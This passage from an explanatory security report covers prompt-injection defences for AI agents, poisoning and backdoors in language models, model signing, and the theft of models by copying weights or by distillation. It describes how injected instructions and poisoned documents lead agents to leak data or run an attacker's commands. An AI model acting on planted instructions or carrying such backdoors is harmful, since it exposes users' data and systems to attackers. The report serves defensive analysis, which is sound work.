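| *SecureClaw* | Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |

CaMeL stopped every attack in both tests, including all 629 in *SecureClaw*, but completed only about 30% of ordinary tasks. In *AgentSys*, that was less than half the rate without any defence. Progent let through 24 of the 629 attacks but completed twice as many tasks as CaMeL. A company might accept Progent's higher risk for an assistant that books meeting rooms, but not for one that can make payments.

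The 30% probably overstates the loss for a company using a current model. Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models and found that the loss tended to be smaller with more capable ones. CaMeL depends on a model that can write a correct plan without reading the content first, and weak models are bad at this. Even a strong model will struggle with open-ended requests such as "deal with whatever this email asks", because the plan depends on the email. These requests are probably the hardest for CaMeL to handle, and they are also the easiest to attack.

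Using two models also adds to running costs. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security start-up, estimate that it roughly doubles the number of calls to a model. Somebody also has to write and maintain separate rules for each tool, and a large organisation may have hundreds.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, all using CaMeL, in which one searched a database, another sent messages and the third coordinated the other two. The coordinating agent treated the database's contents as untrusted but included them in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions. An instruction planted in the database made the messaging agent send job applicants' details to an outsider.

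In their wider tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with a revised version that keeps untrusted data separate when agents communicate. The 0.2% rate is low, but a purpose-built attack had already succeeded against agents protected in the same way. A company that adds a second agent to a protected assistant therefore can't assume that the protection extends to both.

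### Meta's Rule of Two

Most companies can't rebuild their assistants around CaMeL, but they can often choose what an assistant may reach. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for that choice. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
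- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task requires all three properties, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the company should have another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its last property also includes actions such as deleting a file or making a booking. The rule therefore also covers attacks that expose no data.

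Meta supports the rule with reasoning and examples rather than measured results. It acknowledges that some work, such as a task that runs unattended overnight, is hard to fit into the rule, and that an agent that follows the rule can still give a user false information. It also acknowledges that a user may approve a harmful action without reading it. Tallam and Miller likewise warn that people who see too many security prompts begin to approve them by reflex. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a replacement for it.

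### An email assistant before and after

Suppose a manufacturer gives its sales staff an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches each employee's mailbox and files, and sends replies. The assistant has all three of Meta's properties. An attacker sends a salesperson an email with a hidden instruction to find the company's lowest acceptable prices and send them to an outside address.

The company has a filter that stops 95 out of 100 emails containing prompt injections. The other five reach the model, and any one of them could leak the prices, because the assistant can find and send them without asking anyone. The company then keeps the same filter and model but cuts the assistant's permissions.

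| Permission | Before | After | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mail from strangers | Yes | Yes | The instruction still reaches the model |
| Searching mail and files | Everything the employee can open | Only the conversation it is answering | The assistant can't find the prices |
| Sending mail | To anyone, immediately | Drafts only, which the employee sends | The assistant can't send anything itself |
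| Loading web addresses in its answers | Any address | Approved sites only | The route that EchoLeak used is closed |

The same five emails still get past the filter, and the model may still try to obey them. But the assistant can no longer open the price list, so the attack fails even if the salesperson approves the draft without reading it. The restriction on searches follows David C's recommendation that a model should have no more privileges than an outsider while it processes that outsider's text. A customer who writes to the sales team has normally seen the conversation already, so revealing it to that customer exposes very little.

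The last row matters because a company can easily overlook a route by which data can leave. OpenAI warns that requiring approval before an agent sends a message doesn't prevent disclosure through another route the agent is allowed to use. If the company had restricted only outgoing mail, an attack like EchoLeak could still have sent the prices out in a web address.

The cuts make the assistant less useful, because it can no longer look up last year's contract to answer a customer's question, and the salesperson has to send every reply. The company could restore some of the lost usefulness with a separate assistant that searches all the files but never reads mail from outside or sends anything. Neither arrangement stops an injected instruction from distorting a summary or adding a false claim to a draft, so the salesperson still has to read what the assistant writes.

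## Why can poisoned data and models pass existing checks?

Most checks on a downloaded file show who supplied it and whether anyone has changed it since. Poisoning can happen earlier, while a developer is gathering training data, so a model file can be genuine, intact and harmful. Tests may not reveal the problem either, because a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears. For most organisations, false entries in the documents an AI assistant looks up are a more immediate danger. Tighter control over who can edit those documents reduces this danger.

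### What a hash and a signature prove

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash, so a company that knows the correct hash can tell whether its copy matches the original. But an attacker who replaces a file on a website may also be able to replace the hash published next to it. A digital signature prevents this. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to forge one.

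A model usually consists of several files, such as its weights and settings. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a single list of every file's hash. The user recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list, ideally after downloading the model and again just before loading it.

Signatures can help users tell who published a model. On the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac described several accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that offer Meta's Llama models. One belongs to Meta, while others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to show that a familiar name doesn't prove a model is genuine. A signature from Meta would distinguish its models from the others, provided that users checked who had signed them.

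A signature can't reveal damage that happened before signing. Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group and works on security at OpenAI, also mentioned interns who sabotaged other interns' work by tampering with a half-trained model. A developer that signed only the finished model would have signed a model that was already damaged. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible, and warns that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

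### Malicious code and backdoored weights

A model file can contain malicious code that runs when a computer opens it. Pickle, a common format for saving Python data, allows this because loading a pickle file can execute commands stored in it. An attacker could use such a file to steal passwords from a data scientist's laptop before anyone runs the model. Scanners search for suspicious commands, and the safetensors format avoids the problem by storing the model's numbers without executable code. A company can also ban pickle files.

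A backdoor is spread across the same weights that produce the model's normal behaviour, and it contains no commands for a scanner to find. Maruseac says that nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious. A model whose developer unknowingly used poisoned data could pass both scanning and signature checks. HiddenLayer, which sells a model scanner, therefore goes too far when it claims that scanning and signing together provide "comprehensive protection" against supply chain attacks on AI.

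| What went wrong | Signature check | File scanner or safe format | Ordinary tests of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sharing site altered the model after signing | Detects it | Detects only malicious code | May miss it |
| An impostor uploaded a lookalike model | Detects it if the user checks who signed | Detects only malicious code | May miss it |
| The developer's own file contains malicious code | Misses it | May detect or block it | May miss it |
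| Poisoned training data created a backdoor | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it unless a test includes the trigger |

### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on poisoning during pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights).

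The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They tested the models on 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but the attack failed with 100.

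The experiment showed that 250 documents can make a model produce gibberish, not that they can make it steal data. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. A company would probably notice such output quickly. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety rules.

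A separate test in the same paper involved more harmful behaviour. Researchers fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter Llama model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This is relevant to companies that fine-tune a model on their own data, such as customer-service conversations.

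### Why the number matters more than the percentage

Earlier researchers often assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. This made larger models look much harder to poison, because they train on more text. The table compares that assumption with the experiment's result, using the average length of the poisoned documents.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poisoned documents needed for a 0.1% share | Documents that worked | Their actual share |
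|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | About 7,000 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | About 24,000 | 250 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | About 83,000 | 250 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | About 155,000 | 250 | 0.00016% |

If the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, extra data from the open web gives the attacker more places to plant the same 250. Adding clean data would force the attacker to plant more documents if poisoning required a fixed share of the training data. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of poisoned documents in a larger dataset. Clean text probably does little to weaken the backdoor because it rarely contains the trigger.

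The rule applies to backdoors but not to every kind of damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) compared clean models with models trained on corrupted text and found that general language quality fell as the corrupted share rose. A small number of bad documents might therefore create a backdoor without noticeably affecting the model's normal work.

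### Would the poison survive?

An attacker first has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied whether an attacker could do this by commenting on web pages. They inserted poisoned comments into stored copies of pages to avoid harming real sites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. About 72% of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to remove poor-quality text. Overall, a poisoned comment could reach the training data through about 0.13% of pages.

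At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. But most attempts would fail only because the page had no comment section. By the same figures, an attacker who skipped those pages would need to try about 6,300, although moderators might delete some of the comments. Even 250 comments might not be enough. The comments averaged under 40 words, while the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, or probably more than 1,000 words.

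The poison also has to survive post-training. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over another, then gave them clean instruction training. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, but a model with 709 million kept less than 15%.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite relationship with size. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent produce a command to download and run an attacker's program. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once.

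| Model size (parameters) | Trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's request | Trigger was a rare string in other text |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

This is much stronger evidence of possible harm than the gibberish experiment, but the attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of requests in a single training run. A run with 20 times as many documents reached 0.8%, so such small differences may be chance. The study doesn't show that a few hundred documents can make a commercial agent act against its user.

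Another experiment suggests that later training can remove a backdoor completely. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning by poisoning 2% of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, but further training on clean preference data deactivated it. The backdoors and training methods in these studies differ too much to establish when a backdoor will survive, and all the models were much smaller than the largest commercial ones.

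### False documents in an assistant's library

An attacker who can edit the documents an assistant looks up doesn't need to change the model or wait for anyone to train it. The edit can take effect as soon as the system adds the altered document to its search index.

Suppose a company's assistant answers staff questions from a shared folder. An attacker who has taken over an employee's account adds several documents giving a false bank account number for a supplier. When someone in accounts asks where to send the next payment, the assistant finds the documents and repeats the false number. Unlike a prompt injection, the documents contain only a false statement and no instructions, so a defence that separates instructions from data does little to help.

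*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of research on attacks, cites PoisonedRAG, an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per target question. The attacker has to anticipate the question and get the documents into the collection the model draws on. An employee or supplier who knows the company's routines could probably do both.

This threat affects many more organisations than poisoned pretraining does, but the damage is easier to repair. Deleting the false documents and rebuilding the search index should restore the correct answers, whereas a developer may have to retrain a poisoned model from scratch. But the company first has to notice that the answers are wrong, and by then it may already have paid the wrong account.

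### Which defences does a data-protection team already run?

*AI Data Security* (2025) is a guide to securing the data that AI systems use. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced the guide on 22 May 2025 and recommended it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

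The guidance lists ten practices:

- using reliable sources and recording where data came from
- checking that data hasn't changed
- signing revisions
- using trusted computing systems
- classifying data and controlling access
- encrypting data
- storing it securely
- using privacy-preserving techniques
- deleting data securely
- assessing risks regularly

Several of these measures are ordinary data protection. The agencies don't say which ones companies already use, so the second column below is an inference from what data-protection teams usually do. The table also includes measures from outside the guidance.

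| Measure | Already in use for other reasons? | What it does against poisoning | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Yes, mainly to limit who can read data | Prevents unauthorised edits if it also limits writing | False entries from an authorised account |
| Encryption and secure deletion | Yes | Very little | Data that was false before encryption |
| Hashes and version histories | Often | Reveal later changes | Data poisoned before the first record |
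| Provenance records | Partly | Help trace a bad source | False data from a trusted source |
| Model signing | Rarely | Reveals altered or impostor models | A backdoor planted before signing |
| AI bill of materials | Rarely | Shows which models used a bad dataset | Poison that nobody has discovered |
| Behavioural tests for backdoors | Rarely | Can find a backdoor if testers guess the trigger | A backdoor with an unknown trigger |

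Tightening control over who can edit files is probably the cheapest improvement. Data-protection teams usually classify files by how much harm would result if a stranger read them. A travel policy or list of suppliers may therefore get weak protection, even though a false entry in it could mislead every employee who asks the assistant about it. A company could restrict the assistant to an approved folder and require a second person to review changes to that folder. This would fail if two employees colluded, or if the reviewer approved changes without checking them.

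Provenance records work best when there is an original version to compare with. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses rather than copies of the content. If a domain on the list expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the content. According to the NSA guidance, attackers can gain enough control to poison some datasets this way for as little as $60. A hash of the original content would reveal the replacement. But a developer that collects pages directly from the web has no trusted original to hash, and the guidance advises against using such data unless the developer has the resources to check it.

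The guidance suggests that companies using someone else's model ask the supplier to certify that its training data contained no known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromised data, a supplier could sign it honestly even if its model contained a backdoor that nobody had found.

Other advice in the guidance looks weaker after the October 2025 experiment. The guidance suggests adding clean examples to outnumber a small amount of poison, but Souly and colleagues found that mixing much more clean data with the poisoned examples made little difference. Training on clean data after the poisoned examples did gradually weaken one backdoor. The guidance also treats abrupt changes in a model's performance as a sign of an attack, but a backdoor may cause no change until someone uses the trigger.

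Model signing is spreading but isn't yet routine. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. Maruseac said in July 2026 that the model-sharing site Kaggle could create signatures during uploads. He described automatic signature checks in PyTorch and other software that loads models as a possible future step. Without such checks, many users will be protected only if they or the sharing site check the signatures.

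An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and other components that went into a system. Maruseac hopes that software will generate these lists from signed provenance records, so a company that discovers a bad dataset can find every model trained on it. That would speed up the response to poisoning, but somebody would still have to discover the bad dataset.

Ordinary behavioural tests are poor at detecting poisoned models, and even thorough testing could miss them. In Hu and colleagues' study, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned agents never produced the malicious command on a standard set of harmless tasks, and did so in at most 0.06% of attempts on another set without the trigger.

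Hu and colleagues therefore recommend giving the agent only the privileges it needs, isolating it from other systems and requiring human approval for risky commands. If an agent can't download and run outside programs, their backdoor fails whatever the trigger is. These limits don't help when an assistant gives an employee a false bank account number, so the employee should confirm it with the supplier before paying.

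## How far do existing controls prevent model theft?

Existing controls can do a lot to protect a weights file, because a thief has to break in and steal it as they would any other valuable file. They do much less against someone who sends a model ordinary questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic says Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy abilities from its Claude models this way. It reports good results from new defences, but only a model's supplier can run them. Most organisations own no model worth copying, so many are probably right to rank model theft low.

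### Stealing the weights file

A thief who copies a model's weights file gets the model without paying for the data, algorithms and computing power that the developer used to build it. The standard study of how to prevent this is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND. They identify 38 attack routes, which Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* lists in nine categories. The first two categories are running unauthorised code, for example through an unpatched software flaw, and abusing existing credentials.

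Software flaws and stolen credentials were also among the main ways attackers got into the breached organisations in Verizon's data, so a company that patches quickly and limits who can open the file containing its model's weights is already protecting them.

The RAND report also defines five security levels by the attacker each should withstand. *Security*, an undated talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 against criminal syndicates or insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the developer a priority target. The speaker guessed that most leading AI laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, but no laboratory had confirmed this publicly.

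Later work has concentrated on level 5, the top level. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn it into a standard that AI companies could adopt, while the companies' security teams try not to slow down development. A bank with a fraud detector needs to withstand criminals and dishonest employees, but it probably doesn't need level 5.

Encryption protects a stored copy of the weights, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, so an attacker who controls that computer may still get them. Monitoring outgoing traffic helps because large models take a long time to transfer. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. Transferring it would take about three hours at 100 megabits per second, or 13 days if the company capped that server's outgoing traffic at 1 megabit per second.

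Many companies that fine-tune a model produce only a small add-on file, called an adapter, which changes how a public model behaves. A 200-megabyte adapter would take under half an hour to steal, even with the cap. The adapter, which is the part the company owns, can therefore be much easier to steal than the model it modifies.

### Copying a model through its answers

The second route needs no break-in. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated it in 2016 in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, using simple models that returned exact scores. Suppose a lender's model uses two facts about an applicant, x₁ and x₂, to calculate the probability p of default:

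ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The attacker wants the three numbers b, w₁ and w₂. Setting both facts to 0 returns p = 0.50, so b is 0. Setting only x₁ to 1 returns 0.27, so w₁ is about −1. Setting only x₂ to 1 returns 0.88, so w₂ is about 2. After three questions the attacker has the whole model and can work out that an applicant with both facts set to 1 would score about 0.73. For a model of this kind with 20 inputs, an attacker needs only 21 well-chosen questions.

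Nobody can solve a large language model with a few equations, so the copier trains another model to imitate its answers. This is distillation, and developers routinely do it to their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Unauthorised distillation usually goes roughly like this:

1. The copier gets access, often through a reseller that runs many accounts under false names.
2. It sends prompts that concentrate on a valuable skill, such as writing software.
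3. It collects the answers and, if possible, the reasoning the model wrote before answering.
4. It removes poor examples and trains its own model on the rest.

The copier can also have the stronger model grade answers from the copier's own model, then train that model on the grades. Either way, the copier ends up with a different model from the one it would get by stealing the stronger model's file.

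| | Stolen weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the copier gets | The same model | A different model with some of the same skills |
| What it still needs | Computers to run the model | A model of its own, and computers to train it |
| Training data | May be partly recoverable from the weights | Only what appears in the answers |
| Safeguards | Included, but further training can remove them | Don't carry over, according to Anthropic |

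### What Anthropic reported in 2026

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. The company accused three Chinese AI developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the three allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

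The three counts add up to the total, but all the figures come from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) took both headline figures from Anthropic's post, so its article doesn't confirm them independently. Anthropic based its accusations on internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies that had seen the same activity. The company competes with those it accuses. It also supports restrictions on chip exports to China and says these findings justify them.

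Anthropic later described larger campaigns. In a June letter to two US senators, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The periods overlap, so the two figures can't be added together.

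In September, the US government supported the accusations in an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names the three companies accused in February, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). It refers to "millions of exchanges" but does not confirm Anthropic's counts.

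Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It states that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the advisory itself dates R1's release to early 2025. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or merged several campaigns into one list.

The companies Anthropic accused have given little public response. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't respond to a request made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba hadn't replied to the state-run newspaper Global Times when the paper reported on the June letter (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

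A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the allegations in the US advisory groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies use too, according to Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Anthropic and the US agencies agree that the technique is legitimate in itself. They object to secret, unauthorised copying through false accounts, which the ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't address.

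It is also unclear how much the copying helped. The US agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, and Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Neither claim shows how good the Chinese models would have been without Claude's answers.

### Why a limit on each account misses the campaign

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, but usage varied widely between companies. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, while the accounts used by the other two companies averaged fewer than 600.

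Anthropic's later figures also give the length of each campaign, which makes it possible to estimate daily use.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 29 million | 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 |

The dates in the first row come from eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. An honest programmer whose coding assistant sends a request for every step of a task could easily exceed 26 requests a day. A limit of 100 requests a day would have affected Alibaba on its busiest day, but it would not have affected the average account in the other three rows, and it would have annoyed many real customers.

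A stricter rate limit mostly leads someone copying a model to open more accounts. If Anthropic had limited each account to 20 exchanges a day, Alibaba's operators could have collected the same 29 million exchanges with about 32,000 accounts instead of 25,000. Rate limits still make copying more expensive, and they work better against someone who can't easily get new accounts.

### Identity checks, bans and contracts

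To limit that supply of accounts, Anthropic can require suspicious users to prove who they are, and it bans those who fail. But resellers also use access keys stolen from customers whose identities are real, and some copiers don't need an account. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect such records itself.

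Suppliers can also detect copying by looking for patterns shared across accounts. A request to act as an expert data analyst is harmless on its own. If hundreds of accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, pay with the same cards and become busy at the same moments, they probably belong to one operation. The supplier can then ban the whole group, but when Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. The US agencies recommend that AI companies and cloud providers share what they find, because copiers spread their requests over several suppliers.

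Contract terms do little to stop a company that signs up under false names from another country. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that its terms already ban the use of Claude to develop competing models, and that technical enforcement avoids helping those "most willing to violate these terms". Contract terms are more useful against a known customer in the same country. For example, a firm that catches such a competitor copying its pricing tool can cancel the competitor's subscription and may be able to sue.

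Watermarks might provide evidence for such a case. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's answers, such as a slight preference for certain words, and a model trained on those answers may pick up traces of it. The owner would find these traces only after the copying, and the copier could weaken the pattern by rewriting the answers before training on them.

### Making the answers less useful

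Anthropic has also tried to withhold the material that copiers value most, Claude's full reasoning. Claude now shows only a summary, and the API returns a coded reference to the full version so that Claude can continue from it later. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved those references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the original reasoning.

In response, Anthropic restricted where the references work, stopped new accounts from editing the conversation that precedes the reasoning, and added a two-stage filter for extraction attempts. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that these measures had reduced the data harvested by copiers by around 90 to 99%.

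KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that Anthropic took these measurements itself, without an independent audit. They count only reasoning extracted on Anthropic's own platform, so they don't show whether the copiers moved to another supplier. The range is also wide. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by the same proportions, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain, and the higher number is nearly as large as the three February campaigns together. This comparison is rough because Anthropic measured extracted reasoning rather than exchanges.

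These defences can also affect honest users. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* says Anthropic reports that its filter wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. That could still mean up to 1,000 mistakes in every million legitimate requests, and Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks since late September. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company has also turned away substantial revenue. A smaller supplier might hesitate to ban thousands of paying accounts.

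The US agencies go further and recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. A customer wrongly suspected of copying may rely on a deliberately worse answer, whereas they would notice a blocked request.

### Is it reasonable to rank model theft low?

Very few respondents in the Cloud Security Alliance's finance survey put model theft among their top three risks. This is sensible for organisations that only buy AI services, since they have no model to steal. If a company runs a model whose weights are public, the original file is not secret.

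Even some organisations with their own models would lose little if those models were stolen. Suppose a manufacturer trains a model to predict when its machines will need repair. The model depends on the details of those particular machines, so a competitor could do little with it, and the manufacturer would still have its own copy. Losing customer records would usually be worse. It might be reasonable for the manufacturer to protect the model file with its ordinary access rules and spend nothing more, which would be an example of the rational neglect described earlier.

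The argument is weaker where a copy would help somebody attack the owner. A criminal who steals a bank's fraud detector can privately test thousands of payments against it until one gets through. The failed attempts never reach the bank's own system. The theft itself would cost the bank very little, but the undetected fraud that follows could be expensive.

Fine-tuned models can also contain the information a company most wants to keep private. If a law firm fine-tunes a model on client correspondence, the model may repeat parts of it, so someone who steals the weights may also get confidential letters. The firm should protect the model, the adapter and the training data as strictly as the correspondence. System prompts, the developer's standing instructions to a model, are harder to protect because direct prompt injection can reveal them, so it is safer to keep passwords and negotiating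 positions out of them.

Small scoring models deserve more attention than their size suggests. Grosse and colleagues found that many organisations leave extraction possible. The lender in the example above had its model copied with three queries, too few for any plausible rate limit to stop. It could make copying harder by returning "approve" or "refuse" instead of an exact probability, with almost no downside if customers don't need the number.

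Buyers can also unwittingly contribute to the theft of someone else's model. A company whose access key is stolen may be paying for part of a distillation campaign. Ordinary care with credentials reduces that risk. A cheap reseller may store its customers' conversations and sell them as training data.

Anthropic also found that Moonshot had passed requests to Claude from some customers who believed they were using Moonshot's own Kimi model. One of these customers, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, had included internal code and working credentials, so the attack on Anthropic's model also exposed that company's data.

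## What do security teams lack?

Most security teams have a written AI policy and have extended older tools to cover AI. They more often lack a reliable list of their AI systems, someone responsible for them, records of what the systems did, and experience attacking them. Ordinary response plans also leave a gap, because they rely on isolating the damaged part, finding out what happened to it and installing a clean copy, all of which are hard with a poisoned model.

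### What companies said in 2020

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), an early study of how industry handles attacks on models. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. Eighteen organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 were in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, where one would expect more care than average.

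Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems. Only five of the 28 organisations had working knowledge of attacks on models. Six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

Kumar and colleagues asked 28 organisations to choose the one attack that would hurt them most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft, and seven chose one of two attacks that reveal training data. Yet Kumar and colleagues report that organisations cared most about attacks that could breach privacy. The list had no option for an ordinary data leak, so a bank worried about client records had to pick whichever attack seemed most likely to expose them. The full tally is also slightly wrong, because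 it adds up to 29 choices from 28 organisations.

The researchers suggest that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to write abusive messages in 2016. One financial technology company mentioned Tay when explaining why it feared its own system might give customers inappropriate recommendations.

Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning software was secure against attacks because large companies such as Google and Facebook had released it. Ten of the organisations used machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the supplier to make it robust. These beliefs may explain some of the inaction better than indifference, since a team has little reason to hire someone for a problem it thinks its supplier has handled.

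### Which gaps have closed since?

Kumar and colleagues compared the state of machine learning with the Security Development Lifecycle, Microsoft's process for building secure software, and listed what was missing at each stage. They asked for a shared catalogue of attacks, and this is where improvement has been clearest. The August 2026 release of MITRE's ATLAS catalogue contains 101 techniques, 37 countermeasures and 68 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *AI agent security*.

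Microsoft also appears to have extended the process to cover AI. *Enterprise Security in the Agentic AI Era*, an unsigned online guide, dates the extension to February 2026 and says it covers six areas, including threat modelling, monitoring, agents' identities and ways to shut a system down.

| Missing in 2020 | What exists now | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| A shared catalogue of attacks | ATLAS | Some cases are researchers' demonstrations |
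| Rules for secure development | Microsoft's reported extension for AI | Whether other developers follow such rules |
| Tools that examine a model before use | Scanners for malicious code in model files | Backdoors in the weights |
| Logs and alerts that security analysts can use | Prompt logging and monitoring | Most organisations don't use them |
| Adversarial testing, partly automated | Specialist testers and automated attacks | Most organisations have never tested |
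| Numbers and severity scores for flaws | Entries such as the one for EchoLeak | Official scores can disagree, as they did for EchoLeak |
| Plans for response, investigation and repair | US guidance on incidents with AI agents, from October 2026 | Investigating and repairing a poisoned model |

The researchers also proposed centres where customers could inspect a supplier's code and models, like those Kaspersky and Huawei had set up for ordinary software. It is unclear how far AI suppliers have adopted the idea.

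In several rows, a suitable tool exists but most organisations don't use it. This is a change from 2020, when security chiefs who wanted such tools had few to choose from.

### Knowledge

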